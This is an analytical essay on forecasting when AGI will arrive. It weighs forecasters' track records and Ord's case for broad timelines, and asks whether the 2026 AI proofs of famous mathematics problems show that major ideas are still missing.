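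Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has made the strongest claim. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, he suggested that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about then, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so what Brockman calls AGI does not match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work.

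These people have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and OpenAI may do the same in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In a video Anthropic made for investors before the sale, Amodei predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease will be relics of the past in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. At the planned price of $70 to $78 a share, the sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion for the company.

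People can have motives besides money for giving an early date. Hassabis has admitted that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to take AI seriously. The heads of AI companies have also called for slower AI research, which is hard to explain as salesmanship alone. 80,000 Hours gives their views some weight because they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

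Outsiders can now check a little of the AI companies' internal evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the test scores of three unreleased models, and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up the development of better AI), METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version, so readers can't check it themselves.

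## How sure anyone can be

Well-informed people who have studied the same evidence expect AGI anywhere from 2027 to the 2070s. Toby Ord thinks this disagreement should make all of them less confident. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that everyone should hold a broad timeline rather than a short or long one, giving a serious chance both to the next few years and to dates many decades away.

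Ord also argues that forecasters should give weight to the views of people who disagree with them. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving after 2050, and an equally well-informed colleague gives it 60%. Each is about equally likely to be the one who sees the matter more clearly, so the first forecaster should put the chance at about 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60%, or 31%. Sticking to 2% would mean treating the colleague as almost certainly wrong. Ord adds that the people who disagree about AGI come from different fields, and that no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb.

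He also points out that forecasters known for one date usually have a wide range of dates in mind. Kokotajlo's median, for example, was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's Forethought essay divides the same forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability. Epoch AI collected the leading forecasts in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

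Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is broader still. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from roughly 2029 to 2126, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A rough interpolation between his median and the far end of the interval puts about a quarter of the probability after 2066, but only about 4% between 2066 and 2076. Under a forecast this broad, a late arrival is a substantial possibility, even though the chance of it falling in any particular late decade is small.

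Kokotajlo has changed his forecast since Ord wrote. He had previously given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its AI prompted the change.

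### Mixing forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is a *mixture*, which averages the probabilities that different people give for each year. Here are two invented forecasts and their equally weighted mixture.

| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2029 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2032 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2040 | 82% | 10% | 46% |
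| 2042 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% | 24% | 57% |
| 2052 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| 2065 | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| 2070 | 98% | 90% | 94% |

A's 80% interval is 17 years long, from 2028 to 2045, and B's is 30 years long, from 2040 to 2070. The mixture's interval is longer than either, at 36 years, from 2029 to 2065, because it has to cover both the early dates that are likely under A and the late dates that are likely under B.

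Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities would give the same median, 2042, but hide the disagreement. The interval would run from 2034 to about 2058, only 24 years, so the combined forecast would look more certain than B's without any new information to justify it.

When forecasts are mixed equally, the variance of the mixture, a standard measure of its spread, is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation. If that holds for AGI dates, the mixture has about twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast, which makes its spread about 1.4 times as wide.

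Combining forecasts makes sense only if they all predict the same event. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and Ord thinks an equal mixture of their three forecasts is a reasonable choice. By March 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

### Whether every forecaster deserves equal weight

Ord's argument depends on treating the people who disagree as equals. Some may know more or reason better, in which case the others should get less weight. In the invented example, someone who trusted A four times as much as B would move the median from 2042 to about 2035. The 80% interval would still run to the late 2050s, more than a decade past the end of A's own interval. The range becomes narrow again only if one dismisses B almost completely.

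Forecasters also copy one another. According to Forethought, Dwarkesh Patel reproduced an illustrative distribution that Benjamin Todd uses, and said it pretty much represented his own uncertainty. Counting both men's forecasts would count the same distribution twice. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo gets a doubling time of 3.6 months for coding uplift (minus one) from Anthropic's surveys, but estimates five months because he partly defers to Lifland and another researcher. Deferring to a well-informed colleague is sensible, but it makes a group look more unanimous than its evidence justifies. A mixture of their forecasts will then be too narrow, whereas including badly informed people can make it too wide.

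Some evidence suggests that combining opinions helps. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. On the questions whose answers are now known, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But to decide whether some people's opinions deserve more weight than others', we need to know who has been right about AI.

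### The dates that have already passed

The field's founders were much too optimistic. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference expected ten people to make "a significant advance" on problems such as language and creativity in two months, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky wrote that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

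These predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, concludes that the excitement from 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. After 1973, few experts said human-level AI might come within a couple of decades.

For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and predictions current in 2012 closely resembled those that had already failed. Some of today's forecasts also fall in the 15-to-25-year range, including Erdil's 20 years and the 18 years from the last AI Impacts survey. They may still be right, but the pattern is a reason to ask for the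 argument behind such a date.

The old record is also lopsided. A prediction that AGI will come by 1985 fails in 1985, but a prediction of 2070 can't turn out to be too late until AGI exists. Every prediction whose date has passed was therefore bound to be too early, however cautious forecasters were in general. Simon's failure shows that an eminent researcher can be badly overconfident, but we can't infer from it whether forecasters as a group lean early or late.

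Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. In May 2023, when he left Google, he said he no longer believed this, and soon afterwards he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". The abilities of language models had surprised him, and he had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains in some ways, since many copies can share what each one learns. His change of mind shows that someone who knew the field well found the evidence persuasive, but his earlier range could still prove right.

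Hinton has also been wrong in the opposite direction. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining in a June 2026 interview that faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He said he had also based his view of the profession on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He estimates that about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have federal approval, so his prediction was closer to right about that task than about radiologists' jobs.

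### What forecasters have missed since 2022

The 2022 tournament offers a better test because people gave probabilities in advance. Researchers have scored 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
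|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But improvements in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Still, the experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

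Both groups overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not underestimating technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true figure. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That result gives some support to methods that extrapolate AI progress, although the test covered only about three years.

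Later forecasts were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had already solved three of the fifteen between them. With so few problems, a modest improvement can raise the score a lot.

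Todd compared forecasts with results in October 2026, including forecasts he had made for the same panel.

| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
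| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The most striking case is FrontierMath, where AI reached roughly the score Todd had forecast for 2030 more than three years early, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

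The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, which could take several years, but if it holds up, the median forecast was 28 years too late, which may be the largest miss. The same survey's forecast for HLMI was 2042. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

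### Evidence that forecasters did better

Some forecasters have come much closer. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people replied. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
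|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

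They were nearly exact on two benchmarks, a little high on one and too low on the other two. They also underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would worry.

Earlier comparisons are mixed as well. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the first AI Impacts survey, which asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones, with what had happened six years later. It judges the forecasts "just right" overall. But forecasts can be about right on average and still miss the developments that matter most. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who helped write another review of the evidence, concludes that language models surprised researchers and superforecasters alike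 in 2022 and 2023.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which made dozens of checkable claims about 2025 to 2027. For each number, it estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario reached some level in 12 months and the real world took 18, the pace would be about 67%. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its market value was well behind.

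By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of that rise may be because they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. A different way of averaging had also given 75% or more in the first grading. Even if they graded their own work somewhat generously, a scenario that many readers found absurd in 2025 has been closer to events than most forecasts. Its largest claims, that AI will automate its own research and then become superintelligent, concern 2027 and are still untested.

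Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but only a little. He says anyone who took their forecasts for the next six months and allowed 6 to 18 months instead would have done pretty well. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a little over 80% of the company's code, so the prediction was late even where it was most likely to come true.

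Anthropic has made a more important forecast, which can be checked soon. In March 2025, it told the American government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives reasons to doubt this. A newer forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about a year later. Other enthusiasts have been completely wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, on his own fairly narrow definition, by the end of 2025.

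### What these errors say about AGI

Recent forecasting errors have mostly come from expecting too little, so anyone who still expects slow progress on benchmarks should probably bring that forecast forward. It is less clear what these errors mean for the date of AGI, because the scored forecasts cover test results, revenue and tasks over one to three years. No one has yet scored a modern forecast of AGI's date over decades, and forecasting that far ahead may take different skills.

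So far, there is little evidence that forecasters with better short-term records hold different views about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance. Experts' better record on AI is a reason to trust them over superforecasters about next year's models, but we can't yet use it to decide which experts to trust about 2050.

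The reason a person expects a late date also matters. Some people expect one because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, and the results since 2022 count heavily against that. Others expect high scores but think the tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI notes that this is one of the main differences between Lifland and Erdil. A higher score on FrontierMath should change Erdil's forecast much less, although he admits that AI companies' revenue surprised him. Benson-Tilsen can say that he never treated benchmarks as good evidence about general intelligence, in which case the recent results neither refute nor support his forecast.

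Forecasters more often overestimate AI progress as the work gets closer to real jobs. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed even though AI learnt to read scans. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. AGI requires progress on both benchmarks and real work, so a forecaster who corrects only for underestimating benchmark progress may predict AGI too early.

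The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A single answer won't settle much, but a "yes" would favor the experts' figure by nine to one, while a "no" would only slightly favor the superforecasters'.

### When a forecast should move

Critics often treat a changed date as a sign that the forecaster never knew anything. The AI Futures Project complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* after newspapers reported that it had delayed its predictions. The project did move its dates later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026.

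A good forecaster should expect to change their mind but shouldn't know in which direction. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to be encouraging or disappointing. If encouraging evidence would raise the figure to 55%, disappointing evidence must lower it to 25%, because 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 25% = 40%. If they expected the figure to be above 40% either way, they should already have raised it.

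This rule applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date. The median arrival date can move later just because time passes without AGI. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, the median is always about 14 years away, so each year without AGI moves it a year later.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change substantially in little over a year. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2026, those years had moved to 2029 and 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. Interpolating between the new figures puts the chance of AGI by 2031 at about 38%, down from 50%.

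About half of that fall comes from time passing without AGI. If the forecasters had originally put 10% on AGI arriving during those 14 months, its failure to arrive would by itself lower the 50% to 40/90, or 44%. The remaining six points must come from disappointing news or from different people answering. A fall of this size doesn't show that the earlier forecast was unreasonable.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious when the passage of time can't explain them. The AI Futures authors have moved their dates earlier three times in a row, although waiting alone would push the dates later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about the November revisions, Zvi complains that many people were making up for earlier failures to update. In his view, METR's report on Anthropic mostly confirmed what the companies had already said about their pace. That outside check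 was worth something, because the companies benefit from sounding successful, but anyone who already expected METR to confirm the claims should have made most of the revision before reading the report. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date dramatically.

Three consecutive moves in the same direction are also weak evidence of bias. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. And a forecaster who has already fixed a mistake shouldn't correct for it again. Todd says he had fixed both of his errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. Adjusting again for being too slow in early 2025 could make him too fast in 2027.

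## Are major ideas still missing?

Benson-Tilsen expects AGI around 2075 because he thinks it needs several deep ideas that nobody has had yet. Most people who expect it within ten years think present methods, scaled up and extended, will be enough. We can test whether present methods are enough by checking if AI produces new concepts or only recombines old ones when the answer isn't in its training data. We can also check if it learns something lasting from a little experience, as a new employee does.

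"Recombine" is an imprecise word, because people make great discoveries that way too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A machine that found such a connection would be recombining old material, but mathematicians would still admire the result. A fairer test is whether experts learn a new concept from the machine and then use it in their own work.

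### What AI proved in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers Epoch AI knows. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction was needed because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI began to solve open problems in the same year.

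On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August, includes solutions to two more Erdős problems. An early version of Astra produced the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped to write them up. The company said that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, and that nobody had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried a thousand, the ten successes cost about $200,000 each.

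OpenAI also released these ten proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. But Lean checks only the exact statement typed in, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the intended theorem.

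On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, though he didn't understand any of them. His check can catch a broken step but not a wrongly stated theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

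The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether these equations can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that this cost $6 million to $10 million.

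The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians generally think the result is correct. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the 166-page written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones.

OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a stronger result with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they didn't release a data file that others need to check a key step. The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider a prize until a solution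 has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a turning needle can sweep out, and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Experts are still working out what both mean. OpenAI also claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

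Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the Yang–Mills proof on 10 November after checking that its Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the roughly million-line code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

The most important result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their expected pattern. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it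 proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib.

Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), which reprints the full statement, two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. However, the certificate covers only the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general one. Nobody has read the whole argument, and he hasn't released the written version of more than 250,000 pages.

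### Who had the ideas

These results show that language models can do more than repeat answers from their training data, because nobody had these answers before. It is harder to tell how much of the thinking was new and how much of it came from the AI.

Alpöge gives his own account of the proof in a note quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function equals zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", a tool from another part of number theory. Alpöge says he thought of combining two approaches that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the real problem.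 Claude then "far outpaced" him, and suggested how long the chain should be.

If this is accurate, Claude and Alpöge made the kind of new connection that Tao had said might be needed, with Alpöge choosing the direction and Claude supplying much of the invention. But Lean can't check who thought of what. The account comes from an Anthropic employee who announced his proof the day after the company went public, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes. He was also unusually well placed to guide the work, since he had said after university that he dreamed of solving this problem.

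People had also found a route to the other two Millennium results. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year, using AI heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September and used a similar approach, according to Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their work than it admitted, which the company denies. Even without a leak, it helps to know that a problem can be solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

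The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. On this reading, AI supplied a lot of skilled labour but no missing idea. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, the mass gap, is "pretty far off" because it has no such groundwork.

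The official description makes Witten's distinction a little less clear. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) points out that the description also says present methods don't suggest how to extend the theory from a finite box to infinite space, which the existence half of the problem requires. If OpenAI's proof does this, the AI may have had to do more than complete Balaban's programme. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis would also be hard to explain as finishing work that people had started, since researchers had long assumed that the hypothesis was true.

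In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. There were six, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and the company has announced one solution and half of another. That is a very high success rate for such hard problems, but the successes came where people had already done much of the preparatory work. We would expect this pattern of successes and failures if present methods were much better at following a promising direction than at finding one.

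The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a surprising move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go players studied that move and learnt from it, but mathematicians haven't yet been able to do the same with the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has compressed the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. A proof that can be shortened more than two-hundredfold probably contains a lot of padding, and people may be able to extract its main ideas fairly soon.

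### Work that nobody can check quickly

Both sides can explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. A computer can check a proof immediately, which gives models in training the quick, accurate feedback that Narayanan finds lacking in law. New fields of thought also lack this feedback, because researchers may need decades to find out whether a concept was worth having.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the methods won't carry over far beyond subjects such as mathematics and coding, leaving AI that solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. The two views differ mainly over how much valuable work people can make testable.

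AI research involves both kinds of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. This fits the sceptical view that agents can carry out experiments without knowing which findings matter. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two papers, and researchers may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. Stronger models have also come out since July.

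Claims about discoveries in natural science are even harder to assess. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The enzyme system may well be real and important, but if the group is right, the case provides little evidence about whether AI can have an original idea. To use a discovery as evidence, we need to know what was in the model's training data and what people told it afterwards.

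In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before any of the results above existed, so the figure doesn't reflect that evidence. Those results haven't proved the respondents wrong, though, since proving theorems isn't AGI, and it's unclear whether a later change in training counts as one of the "current approaches". Repeating the survey now would be much more informative.

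Tao thinks mathematicians should focus less on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. People develop many of their new concepts during this work. If AI could do it too, and mathematicians adopted its concepts, the claim that AI can't form new ones would be very hard to defend. So far, AI has instead produced proofs that still need digesting. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

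### Learning from a little experience, and keeping it

People also learn new tasks from very few examples. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures this with unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July.

On 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because each run used a different *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees and keeps track of. The 62.7% came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, so it is the fair figure for comparisons. The 99.9% came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can take into account at one time.

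The 37-point gap suggests that much of what Astra lacked was a good way to keep track of what it had learnt during a game. This is encouraging for people who expect AGI soon, because engineers improved the score greatly without inventing a new theory of learning. We should also be careful about crediting the higher score to the model alone, because OpenAI designed the features, and they may suit this kind of game better than ordinary jobs. But even 62.7% is far more than a system could score by repeating familiar patterns, unless the games resemble its training data more than their designers intended.

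Neither score measures continual learning, which also requires a system to keep what it has learnt. A standard language model can work with whatever is in its context, and the software around it can save notes for later, but the model itself doesn't change until its developer trains it again. Demis Hassabis still listed this as a weakness in April.

Good notes and a large context may not give an AI all the expertise it needs, though some people think they will. An AI that rereads all its notes each day can pick up where it left off, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much an AI can gain from handling context better. But experienced researchers also have a sense of which approach to try next, and they often can't write it down. Someone can learn from their notes that ten methods failed and still lack that judgement. If most expertise is of this kind, somebody still has to find a way for a model to learn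 from its own work safely and with little compute. That might take one good idea or several, and we can't tell which from the results in mathematics.

### What would change a fair-minded person's mind

The Riemann proof will provide some of the evidence. If mathematicians find a concept in it that they start using elsewhere, and the records show that Claude came up with it, anyone who thinks present methods can't produce new concepts should largely give up that view. If they find a very long chain of known techniques in a direction chosen by Alpöge, the proof will mainly be evidence that AI can work skillfully through very long arguments.

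An AI proof of the mass gap would be even more persuasive, because Witten said in advance that there is no groundwork to build on. Suppose someone thinks major ideas are as likely to be missing as not. They might give AI a 50% chance of proving the mass gap by the end of 2028 if nothing is missing, and a 10% chance if something is. A proof by then should raise their probability that nothing is missing from 50% to 83%. If 2028 ends without one, they should lower it to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one such success would count for more than a few years without one.

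Researchers could also train a model only on texts written before a certain year and see whether it arrives at ideas that people had later. This would avoid the problem with the enzyme case, because later findings couldn't have leaked into the training data. The test would be hard to run well because old texts are scarce, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from.

Outside mathematics, the most useful step would be to repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with dozens of papers and judges who don't know which ones AI wrote. If AI's papers did as well as people's, the claim that it can't do uncheckable work would be much weaker. If they kept failing for several years while scores on checkable tasks rose, the case for a missing idea would be much stronger.

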